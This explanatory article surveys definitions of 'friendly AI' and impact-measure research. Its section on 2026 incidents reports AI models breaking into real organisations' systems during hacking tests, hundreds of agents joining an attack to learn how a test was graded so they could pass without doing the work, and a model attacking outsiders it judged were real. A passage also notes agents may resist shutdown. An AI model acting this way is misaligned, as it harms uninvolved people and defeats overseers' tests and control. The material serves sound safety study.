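# Judging whether an AI system is friendly by its effects, its restraint or its successors

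## What it means to call an AI system friendly

A friendly AI system is reliably good for humanity, or at least not ruinous to it. The phrase comes from discussion of very capable machines that can make plans and carry them out in the world. It has little to do with manners, since a charming system may still be dangerous. People who use the phrase roughly agree on this meaning, but they disagree about what a system must do or be like to qualify. Some judge a system by its effects, some by the harms it never commits, some by the further systems it builds, and some by its internal values and design.

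### Where the term comes from

The term "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) applied the term to the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. These included systems far beyond human ability. A designer therefore could not rely on a system's limited intelligence or false beliefs to prevent harm, since those safeguards would fail as the system improved.

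From the start, the word "friendly" referred to an AI system's conduct and left the mechanism open. A designer might copy the human instincts for friendship or do something else entirely, so long as the result was "a set of external behaviors that a human would roughly call" friendly. But most of the book is about mechanism. Its subtitle is *The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures*, and its longest chapter covers how to build a goal system that would produce the right conduct.

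Yudkowsky expected that twenty futurists asked which behaviours are friendly would give twenty different answers, and he tried to clear away the disagreements that were not really about friendliness. Some arise because people picture the machine in different jobs, so he let the friendly action depend on whether the system runs, for example, a city's traffic or a solar system. Others come from different beliefs about facts. He imagined a planet where the main political dispute is over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, and each believes that its own side produces fewer. A friendly traffic controller would send the cars to whichever side is in fact safer, so nobody would need to settle the dispute beforehand.

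The remaining disagreement is about values, and the opening chapter is tentative about it. Yudkowsky's usual short summary included an end to involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity, but he meant it for fellow humans, not as an instruction to a machine. He considered killing a person nearly always unfriendly, but allowed for a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has asked for it. He also wrote that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had the wrong idea of what that was. This fits a little awkwardly with the first definition, because if all the programmers can be mistaken, what they would roughly call friendly cannot be the final standard.

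### Four senses of one word

A decade later the word had spread and its meaning had loosened. Hallquist (2012), in *Work harder on tabooing “Friendly AI”*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, asked writers to stop using the term for a while and say what they meant in its place, which is what "tabooing" a word means there. He had found or inferred four different meanings:

- good effects: a page by the Singularity Institute described a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity;
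- low risk: Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in a paper on question-answering machines, wrote of AI systems designed to be of low risk;
- a stable and desirable utility function: this was the definition of Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, a utility function being a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, which the system then tries to make as high as it can;
- an ideal extrapolation of human values: on this reading the system pursues what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

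A system can be friendly in one of these senses but not in another. A machine that does nothing is low-risk but benefits nobody. A system might do a great deal of good without having anything that could properly be called a utility function. Hallquist pointed out that a flawed extrapolation of human values could still give results that are beneficial on the whole. The third sense is itself ambiguous, since "desirable" might mean ideal or merely good enough, and one reader of the post asked which was meant.

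Confusion arises when a writer switches from one sense of "friendly" to another in the middle of an argument. Hallquist's clearest case concerns an Oracle AI, a system that its makers confine to answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had argued that if someone could design a friendly Oracle, someone could most likely also design a friendly unconfined AI, so the confinement would be unnecessary. If "friendly" means "of low risk", this does not follow, because the Oracle may be of low risk only because it is confined. Its safety would then be no evidence that an unconfined system is safe. The argument does work if "friendly" means "having a safe utility function". A friendly Oracle then stays confined because its own goals lead it to, and whoever can give a machine goals that dependable can probably also give a machine goals that make confinement unnecessary. The "probably" is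 Hallquist's, and it matters because a goal of staying confined may be a good deal easier to specify than a goal of acting well everywhere.

One of the paper's authors replied under the post that they did define friendly AI by its utility function. The author said the words "low risk" came from a personal view that the challenge is to get a superintelligent system that people survive, and that the pleasant things are easy to add afterwards. A reader would not notice this substantial claim about AI from the definition alone.

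Muehlhauser had similarly written that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible". Hallquist was puzzled, because the idea of a machine whose actions benefit people is not obviously incoherent. In his answer, Muehlhauser supposed that the only way to get a beneficial superintelligence is to combine and extrapolate human values, and that nobody ever manages to make sense of doing so. The incoherence is then in the extrapolation. It extends to the idea of a beneficial machine only if there is no other way to get one, and a critic would want to dispute that premise.

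Muehlhauser and Hallquist also disagreed about "Nanny AI", a proposed system that would watch over humanity and hold back dangerous technology. Muehlhauser and Salamon had suggested that building one might require solving every problem involved in building a full Friendly AI, and Muehlhauser concluded that a Nanny AI would therefore really be a Friendly AI. Hallquist replied that even if anyone able to build a Nanny AI could also build a Friendly AI, it would not follow that a Nanny AI is a Friendly AI.

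His larger worry was that this slippage can take the place of an argument. Almost everyone wants AI with good effects, so almost everyone will agree that the world needs friendly AI. If the word then comes to mean a machine with a precisely specified utility function, people will have accepted a particular approach to engineering without anyone having defended it. Since about 2015 researchers have mostly used the term "AI alignment" instead, though they also disagree about what that covers.

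### Criteria and evidence

Some disagreements about friendliness are about what it is, and others are about how to tell whether a system has it. The same distinction applies to bridges. A bridge is sound if it will carry the loads it meets, for as long as it has to stand, without giving way. That is the criterion for soundness. To find out whether a particular bridge meets it, an engineer can recheck the calculations, test samples of the steel, park loaded lorries on the deck, read the maintenance record or inspect the girders. These checks provide evidence of soundness, but they don't make the bridge sound. A bridge with a cable rusted through inside its casing is unsound even if all its inspection reports are clean.

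Two engineers can agree on what makes a bridge sound but disagree about the evidence, because one trusts load tests and the other trusts calculations. Even if they agree about every measurement, they can still disagree about what counts as sound. For example, no further test will settle whether to call a footbridge sound if it will never fall but sways so badly that nobody dares to cross it.

The same holds for AI systems, except that preferring one kind of evidence does not commit anyone to a criterion. Someone who thinks that only a system's effects matter may still want to examine its workings, since these may help to predict its effects. Someone who thinks that only its values matter may have to watch what it does, because there is no way to read its values directly.

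Defining friendliness is also different from knowing how to build a friendly system. One reader of Hallquist's post argued that anyone who knew in enough detail what "Friendly AI" means would already have the source code, just as knowing what quicksort means (it is a procedure for putting items in order) amounts to knowing how to carry it out. Another reader replied that "Friendly AI" corresponds to the result one wants from a sorting procedure, the items in order, which people can want and describe without knowing how to get it. They can even describe something that cannot exist. The halting problem, for example, asks for a general method of deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop. It is easy to specify the method's inputs and outputs, but no such method exists. A criterion of friendliness might likewise be clear even if no system could meet it.

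### Three criteria and a rival view

Under the effects criterion, a system is friendly if its effects are good, or good enough. How it chooses its actions does not matter, so even a machine that decided by tossing coins would qualify if its effects were good.

Under the avoidance criterion, a system is friendly if it never causes certain harms, which someone has listed or found a way to measure. It does not have to do any good.

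Under the successor criterion, an AI system is friendly only if the systems it builds are also friendly. Because the definition uses the word it defines, it applies in turn to the systems those systems build, and so on.

On the inspection view, a system is friendly because of its values and design, and good results without these are luck. Judging a system therefore means examining its design, code or internal workings rather than its record.

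The inspection view combines a claim about what friendliness is with a claim about how to find it, and a person could accept the first while doubting that anyone can read a machine's values. Three of the four positions have rough precedents among the meanings that Hallquist collected: good effects, low risk, and the two that concern a system's goals. The successor criterion has no such precedent, although the word "stable" in Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition comes close. A stable utility function stays the same while the system alters itself, and an altered system is, in a sense, another system.

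### Systems that build systems

Suppose people make an AI system, A, which builds a second system, B, which builds a third, C. Building a system here includes writing its code, training it or substantially shaping it. If A rewrites itself, the changed version counts as B. B, C and any later systems in the chain are A's successors, and A and its successors form a lineage. A's own conduct is what A does itself, excluding what its successors do.

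Suppose A does useful work for years and hurts no one, and its successor B behaves just as well, but B's successor C then does something ruinous. A fails the successor criterion, because C's unfriendliness makes B unfriendly, and B's makes A unfriendly. A passes the avoidance criterion if the list of harms covers only A's own conduct. The effects criterion gives no verdict until someone decides whether the ruin counts as one of A's effects. A supporter of the inspection view would want to know what A's values and design were. Anyone who has to judge A on the day it starts work also lacks evidence about B and C, which do not exist yet.

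In 2001 such a chain was speculation. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its end point as a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "We are not there yet". But AI systems already do part of the work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, succeeded without help in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did far better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%) or writing code for the software that runs finished models (25%). OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI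 reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la …* (2026).

Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic by the company's own count, Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the company's internal data for about eleven weeks. It found that benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders cannot properly check the second finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

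People remain in charge at both companies, and until recently they also supplied the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the researchers responsible for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, Infobae reports that they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One of them credited Codex with key insights. Another claimed the main idea but said it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

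## Friendly because its effects are good

People care how AI systems turn out mostly because of how those systems will affect them. If a machine's decision poisons a town's water, the townspeople fall ill whether the machine was malicious, careless or following a rule. A supporter of the effects criterion judges the machine by the illness it caused.

Judging a system by its effects also doesn't require a theory of machine minds. Philosophers and engineers disagree about what it would take for a computer program to want or intend something, so they would also disagree about whether a program met a definition based on good intentions. Doctors can count the sick and chemists can test the water to measure a system's effects without deciding whether it has a mind.

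A system may also do great harm without having any goals. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give the example of a virus that kills a far more intelligent animal just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. They also cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing investors' use of automated trading systems. Someone who searched each trading program for bad values might have found none, because the harm came from how the programs interacted. Critch and Krueger therefore define an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or anyone would call them agents.

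### Survival as the dividing line

Critch and Krueger give the most careful version of the criterion because they judge whether a very powerful AI system is "misaligned" entirely by its effects. They don't use the word "friendly".

They coin the term *prepotent* for an AI system whose deployment would transform the Earth in a way that is at least as impactful as humanity and that humanity could not stop. "At least as impactful" means the changes would be as significant as everything people have done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. "Could not stop" means no group of people alive at the time could halt or reverse the transformation, even if they all suddenly agreed to try. Altering its course does not count as stopping it.

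A system might become prepotent by outdoing the world's scientists and engineers at research, by copying itself and consuming resources too quickly for anyone to intervene, or by persuading nations to give up control of their resources. It does not have to be more intelligent than people in every field.

Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned if deploying it would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Any system that did this would be prepotent, so "misaligned prepotent AI" and "unsurvivable AI" are two names for the same class.

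Critch and Krueger chose survival because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees on its importance. Beneficial AI is harder to define because the definition would have to say what it means to benefit humanity, and people's preferences are ill-defined, change over time and conflict with one another. Yudkowsky's twenty futurists might give twenty accounts of friendly behaviour, but presumably none would include killing everyone. Critch and Krueger add that, by most definitions, a system that benefited all of humanity would have to preserve humanity's ability to avoid extinction.

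Critch and Krueger argue that a prepotent system would probably fail to meet this standard, low as it may seem, unless people had worked hard to make it safe. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complex food, whereas machines can already operate under the ocean and on Mars. Most large and lasting changes to the Earth would sooner or later remove something that people need. An arbitrary prepotent system would therefore most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrary planet would be. Engineers don't pick systems at random, however, which weakens the comparison. Critch and Krueger accept that the risk depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, and they do not try to estimate it.

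Drawing the line at human survival leaves out most of what people would want from a friendly system. Under this rule, a machine that left a few million people alive in permanent misery would not be misaligned. Neither would one that permanently took control of the Earth and kept everybody comfortable. Yet Critch and Krueger call developing the abilities that could lead to such a loss of control "a considerable and highly objectionable risk". They set aside catastrophes short of extinction to keep their subject manageable, and say this is no judgement on how important those catastrophes are.

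The threshold also doesn't cover some cases of extinction. Humanity might die out even though it could have saved itself at every step, for instance because people stopped caring to. Critch and Krueger call a system that leads to this "extinctive" but not unsurvivable. They also leave open whether humanity would count as having survived if only digital copies of human minds remained. They chose the threshold for their own report and allow that a different one may suit other discussions. The threshold works better as a minimum that any friendly system must meet than as a full account of friendliness.

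### The coin-flipping AI

A more basic difficulty is whether to judge a system by its actual effects or by the effects one should expect from it. An early version of LessWrong's wiki article *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* defined a friendly system as one with "a positive rather than negative effect on humanity". In November 2009 a contributor who signed as Anonym objected on the article's discussion page that good effects were not enough unless the system's design had made them very probable. Another editor agreed and offered to change the page.

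Vladimir Nesov restored the original wording. He called the claim that nobody can reach friendliness by luck "a conclusion down the road, not definition". He had a point, because a definition can state the result people want and leave the methods for achieving it to later research.

In May 2010, Anonym returned with the example of an AI whose first act is to flip a fair coin. The AI destroys humanity if the coin lands heads and solves an outstanding problem in mathematics if it lands tails. Either way, it then destroys itself. Under the wording Nesov had restored, the AI is friendly if the coin lands tails. Anonym thought this silly because the AI had been just as likely to kill everyone.

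The example is awkward for anyone who judges an AI by its actual effects. Two identical copies of this AI could receive opposite verdicts, and nobody could know either verdict in time to use it. If the coin landed heads, nobody would be left to judge the AI.

Nesov answered that before the flip the AI is "on the net bad". He wrote that we judge a system by what we expect from it, and that what will actually happen is not a property of the system. Anonym replied that this conceded the point. Nesov called the article's wording a simplification and invited a better one. They no longer disagreed much about the coin-flipping AI, and their fix was to judge a system by its expected effects.

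### Working out expected effects

To find a system's expected effect, one lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. Suppose that solving the mathematical problem is worth 1 point and that the destruction of humanity is worth minus 1,000,000. The coin-flipping AI then scores

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1,000,000) = −499,999.5.

It fails, as it would on any point scale where the harm of extinction outweighs the benefit of the solution.

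A less clear case is a system that cures many diseases, worth 1,000 points, with probability 0.9995, and destroys humanity with probability 0.0005, or one chance in 2,000. It scores 999.5 − 500 = +499.5, so its expected effect is good, but many people would still refuse to call it friendly. Anonym originally required good effects to be very probable, which is a different test from a positive total. Anyone applying that test would have to decide how large a chance of ruin is too large, and one in 2,000 might well be. If "friendly" means reliably good, a limit on the chance of ruin fits the word better than the total alone.

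Both tests need probabilities, but it is not obvious whose probabilities to use. Nesov spoke of what "you" expect, but people with different information expect different things, so the same machine would count as friendly for one observer and unfriendly for another. Assuming full information does not help much. A coin flip inside a computer is usually calculated from a starting number, and anyone who knew that number could work out the result in advance. For that person, the probability of ruin is either 0 or 1, and the expected effects are the same as the actual effects. A supporter of the criterion therefore has to specify a probability model that sets out which facts about the system and its surroundings to hold fixed and which to treat as uncertain.

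The choices of baseline and horizon are just as important. An outcome's value is usually a gain or loss compared with something else, the baseline. Effects go on for a long time, so we also need a horizon, the date at which we stop counting them.

Suppose an AI system takes over prescribing antibiotics in some country. It prescribes more freely than the doctors did and saves 1,000 extra lives a year for ten years, after which the doctors would have caught up. Prescribing so freely may also breed resistant bacteria, in which case 1,500 extra people will die every year from the eleventh year onwards. A more cautious system, available at the same time, would have saved 600 lives a year for the same ten years, with no risk of resistance.

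This example assumes a 20% chance of resistance, compares the system with the doctors, and counts effects over 30 years. The system saves 10,000 lives in the first decade. Resistance would cause 30,000 deaths over the next two decades, or 6,000 expected deaths at a 20% chance. The expected net effect is 4,000 lives saved, so the system looks friendly. The table shows how the result changes when one choice changes and the others stay the same.

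| Choice that changes | Chance of resistance | Compared with | Years counted | Expected lives saved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | the doctors | 30 | +4,000 | friendly |
| Probability model | 50% | the doctors | 30 | −5,000 | unfriendly |
| Baseline | 20% | the cautious system | 30 | −2,000 | unfriendly |
| Horizon | 20% | the doctors | 60 | −5,000 | unfriendly |

The system and its actions are the same in every row. More research on bacteria might settle whether the chance of resistance is nearer 20% or 50%, but it could not show that 30 years is the right period to count or that the doctors are the right comparison. Those choices are part of defining the criterion, and until someone makes them, "good effects" is too vague to sort systems into friendly and unfriendly.

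Some choices of baseline and time horizon are clearly bad. A developer could excuse nearly any system by comparing it with a worse one that a competitor would have released, but nearly every system would fail a comparison with the best one that anyone could have built. Researchers who try to measure how much an AI system disturbs its surroundings also have to choose a baseline. Counting effects forever does not solve the problem of how far ahead to look, because the total may never settle and nobody can forecast what a prescribing policy will have done in a thousand years.

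The survival line makes some of this easier. Critch and Krueger mostly don't need a baseline, because whether people can live on the Earth doesn't depend on a comparison with some alternative. They also date the catastrophe to when humanity loses the ability to prevent its own extinction. That may happen long before the last person dies, so forecasts don't have to reach as far ahead.

But Critch and Krueger's rule covers a system whose deployment "would bring about" unsurvivable conditions, and both parts of that phrase are hard to apply. If a war was going to make the Earth uninhabitable anyway, for example, deciding whether the system brought this about again requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Critch and Krueger leave the exact meaning of "bring about" open, including whether a system brings about what another system it built does. "Would" doesn't account for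 probability, so the rule can't be applied to the coin-flipping AI until someone decides how high a chance of ruin is enough.

### Harm with a disputed cause

Several events in 2026 show that a harmful effect can be clear while its cause remains uncertain. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It later found a fourth incident, from January.

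At first Anthropic mostly blamed the test. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that they had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise, and that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on how the model understands its situation. Someone who judges strictly by effects would reject that second conclusion, because the organisations suffered the same intrusion whatever the models believed about them.

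By the end of August Anthropic had changed its explanation, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* it blamed both its operational security and two faults in the models. On 9 September it withdrew part of its July account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what the models had written about those beliefs. It now found biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to interpret the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep going even when this could do harm.

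Part of the evidence came from restarting the models partway through the recorded runs and changing what they could see. Stronger signs that the targets were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented much of the harm from Opus 4.7 but little of the harm from Mythos 5. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and it could not trace the biased reasoning to any single cause in training. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

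One result closely resembles the case of the coin-flipping AI. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. In July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model continued the attack most of the time, and Anthropic now says that the stop may have been lucky. Someone who judges by actual effects has to give the model credit for stopping, but anyone who judges by expected effects and has seen the repeated runs should give it very little.

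The Hugging Face attack is harder to assign to one cause, or even to one system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 were in contact, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The set-up was partly at fault, because its designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. But agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was marked, so that they could pass without doing the work.

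METR warns that the records were incomplete and so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Critch and Krueger's broad definition of an AI system allows one to judge the 1,200 agents as a single system that did harm. It leaves open how to judge the roughly 500 agents that were in contact with the others but took no part in the attack.

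These details about causes don't change the verdict for someone who counts only the harm done, but they make a large difference to expected effects. Engineers can remove a fault in a test by repairing the test, but a reckless model will still be reckless in its next job. A forecast of what the system will do elsewhere therefore depends on how much of the harm came from the test and how much from the model.

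In another incident in July, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on people who had nothing to do with the test it was undergoing at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. This time the testers had given it internet access on purpose. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but AISI (2026) still treated it as serious. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated versions of the test, the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies.

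Anthropic also replayed this incident from one point in the record. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Since all four models started from the same situation, the gap is good evidence that the model itself was a large part of the cause. But the 83% figure applies only once a run has reached that point. Estimating the chance of an attack in an ordinary test, and so the model's expected effects, also requires knowing how often its runs get there.

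## Friendly because of what it never does

People who disagree about what a good future would look like can still agree that a machine should not kill them, steal from them or publish their medical records. That is enough agreement for the avoidance criterion, which doesn't require anyone to settle beforehand what the machine should do instead. The list of harms can have just one item, as with Critch and Krueger's survival threshold.

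### The case for a list of harms

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) propose using human rights law to list what an AI system must never do. They use only negative rights, which protect a person from interference, such as the right to life and the protection of property. A positive right, such as the right to education, entitles a person to receive something, and they see little sense in requiring every AI system to help provide it. They argue that most of the world already accepts the negative rights. In a review of 84 published lists of principles for AI, 60 included avoiding harm and 47 included privacy.

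People can agree on a word and still disagree about which cases it covers, and Bajgar and Horenovsky complain that almost none of the lists explain their terms in any detail. They propose a definition modelled on the courts, in which a behaviour respects human rights if and only if a designated system of adjudication would judge that it does. Engineers would train AI systems to predict these judgements and discard any plan likely to be judged a violation, so the adjudicators would hear only a small minority of cases. No other goal could overrule this filter, a rule that *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also highlights in its summary of the scheme.

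The scheme doesn't need a full account of human values, just as a judge can convict a thief without one. But it relies on machines that can foresee the consequences of their actions, and Bajgar and Horenovsky admit that this part is speculative. They call the proposal a partial contribution that may need suitable positive goals to complete it.

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, makes a more ambitious argument. People comparing two answers weigh accuracy, tone, length and much else together, and the right balance depends on who is asking and why. No finite set of rules captures all this. But a prohibition either applies or doesn't, and a checker can test it without knowing anything else about human preferences. Each new prohibition also removes answers from the permitted set and never readmits any. Cheng claims that after enough prohibitions, any answer still permitted will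 be roughly acceptable.

That last step doesn't follow, because a set can keep shrinking without the remaining members being mostly good ones. The answer "I don't know", for example, would still be allowed under a very long list of prohibitions. Some prohibitions also depend on context more than Cheng suggests. Cheng lists revealing private information as a violation, but doctors in a hospital properly share it when they brief each other.

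Cheng cites published experiments, and presents no new ones, in which language models trained only on what to avoid did about as well on mathematics as models trained with standard methods. The proposed explanation is that earlier training had already taught the models which answers were plausible, so ruling out wrong answers left mostly right ones. If so, the prohibitions depended on earlier training to supply the good answers. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and creativity may be hard to define through prohibitions, and recommends prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

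### Safety and liveness properties

Computer scientists have an exact version of the contrast between avoiding harm and doing good. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every possible run belongs to the set.

A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens. One example is mutual exclusion, the rule that only one process at a time may be in a critical section of a program. Without it, two processes that alter the same bank balance together could lose a deposit. Formally, a property is a safety property if every run that violates it has some finite opening part that no continuation can repair. For example, once two processes have been in the critical section together, the run violates mutual exclusion whatever they do afterwards.

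A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, for instance that every request to a server eventually gets a response. By definition, every finite opening part of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. Even a ten-year wait for a response therefore cannot prove the claim false, because the response may still come.

A single observation can refute the claim that an AI system never does something, but no finite record can confirm it. The incidents that Anthropic found in its test runs refute the claim that its models never break into real systems, however many other runs were clean. Even if every run had been clean, a later one could still have refuted the claim. A clean record may make such a claim more credible, but how much more is a statistical question.

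Because the definition covers every run a program can produce, the coin-flipping AI fails it even if the coin lands tails, since one of its possible runs ends in the destruction of humanity. Reaching this judgment doesn't require calculating an expected value. But the avoidance criterion is strict, because almost any machine that acts in the world has some possible run, however improbable, in which someone dies. Like the effects criterion, it probably needs a limit on the chance of harm.

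Alpern and Schneider require the bad thing to happen at an identifiable point. A killing does, but the slow spread of resistant bacteria in the earlier antibiotics example doesn't, unless someone sets a threshold such as a certain number of infections. Whoever writes the list has to turn each gradual harm into a definite event, and people who agree about the harm may disagree about the threshold.

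They also prove that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property. For example, a program is fully correct if it never finishes with a wrong answer and does eventually finish. An AI system that is "reliably good" has to make good things happen, which no safety property can require. One that is "at least not ruinous" only has to keep ruin from happening, and the avoidance criterion deals with this second requirement.

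### Measuring disturbance instead of listing harms

A list of harms may have gaps, and a very capable system is likely to find them. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of an AI told to cure a person's cancer, which could destroy every cancer cell by killing the patient. Its makers can forbid killing, then accidental killing, then imprisonment, then loss of happiness, but the list has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein propose limiting how much the AI changes the world in any respect. Researchers call a number that expresses this change an impact measure.

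Their AI tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's score on the task, R is its impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The score u has an upper bound but the impact R has none, so the AI cannot make up for an enormous impact with an enormous score.

To calculate R, the AI compares the world in which it is running with the world in which nobody ever managed to turn it on. Armstrong and Levinstein give the second world some probability by imagining that the start signal passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. Any two worlds will differ in the position of some atom, so they describe each world only by its answers to perhaps twenty billion assorted questions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference,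 over all possible sets of answers, between the probability of that set with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. If the only question were whether a certain city will have a blackout tonight, and the probability were 30% with the AI on and 1% with it off, R would be 0.29.

Working with probabilities also keeps unpredictable effects from counting as impact. Suppose an AI serves a capricious voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, and this decides a very close election. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it from the breakfast, so the impact is low. The hope is that an AI that seized control of the world would change many answers in predictable ways, but Armstrong and Levinstein did not build or test such a system.

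### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) developed a measure that they could test. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* bases this measure on which situations an agent could still bring about after acting. Breaking a vase, for instance, makes every future with an intact vase unreachable.

Earlier methods asked only whether the agent could get back to one particular state. Any irreversible act then drew the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase could break ninety-nine more at no extra cost. Krakovna and colleagues average over all states instead:

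d = average over all states s of max(R(s′; s) − R(now; s), 0)

R(x; s) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can reach state s from state x, and s′ is the baseline state. Suppose the agent could have reached all ten possible arrangements of a room from the baseline, but only six after breaking a vase. If we ignore how long each arrangement takes to reach, d is 4/10 = 0.4. If the agent breaks a second vase and can reach only three, d rises to 0.7.

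The agent's total reward is its task reward minus β times d, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over an outright ban because some tasks require irreversible acts, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. The penalty makes the measure more useful but sets no absolute limit, since a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of disturbance. To turn the measure back into an avoidance criterion, someone would have to name a level of impact that a friendly system never exceeds.

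### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, AUP for short, gives the agent its main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which it is not supposed to pursue. Before each action, the agent works out how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal if it took the action, and how well if it did nothing for that step. The sum of the differences is the penalty:

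PENALTY(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action, ∅ is doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the best score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i from then on. To keep the units from mattering, they divide the penalty by SCALE(s), the sum of the scores after doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

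where R is the reward for the main task and λ sets the agent's caution.

Suppose a factory robot earns 1 point for delivering a part by the shortest route, which would knock over some paint. It has three auxiliary goals: cleaning the floor, stacking crates and recharging. If it does nothing, it could score 10, 6 and 4 on them, which add up to a scale of 20. After the short route, it could score only 3 on cleaning, still 6 on crates, and 5 on recharging because it would end up nearer the charger. The penalty is the sum of these changes, 7 + 0 + 1 = 8, and dividing it by the scale gives 0.4. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the short route is worth 1 − 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.73.

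A detour around the paint is slower and earns only 0.9, but it changes the auxiliary scores by just 1 in total. It is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.67 × 0.05 = 0.87, so the robot takes the detour. If the designers lower λ to 0.2, the short route is worth 0.92 and the detour 0.89, so the robot goes through the paint.

The robot is penalized for making recharging easier as well as for making cleaning harder. Turner and colleagues count gains because people may want to switch an agent off. An agent that prevents this can achieve far more than one that has been shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from resisting.

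Surprisingly, the designers don't have to choose the auxiliary goals wisely. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Their explanation is that spilling paint or breaking a machine interferes with many goals at once, probably including whatever the designers really wanted.

### What to compare with

All these measures need a baseline, and each obvious choice rewards some strange behaviour.

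If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every lasting change since it began work, even changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant. A customer is about to eat a dish, and eating it would make the starting state unreachable, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent doesn't interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt and break. The vase is broken in the baseline world, so the agent is penalized for as long as the real vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt.

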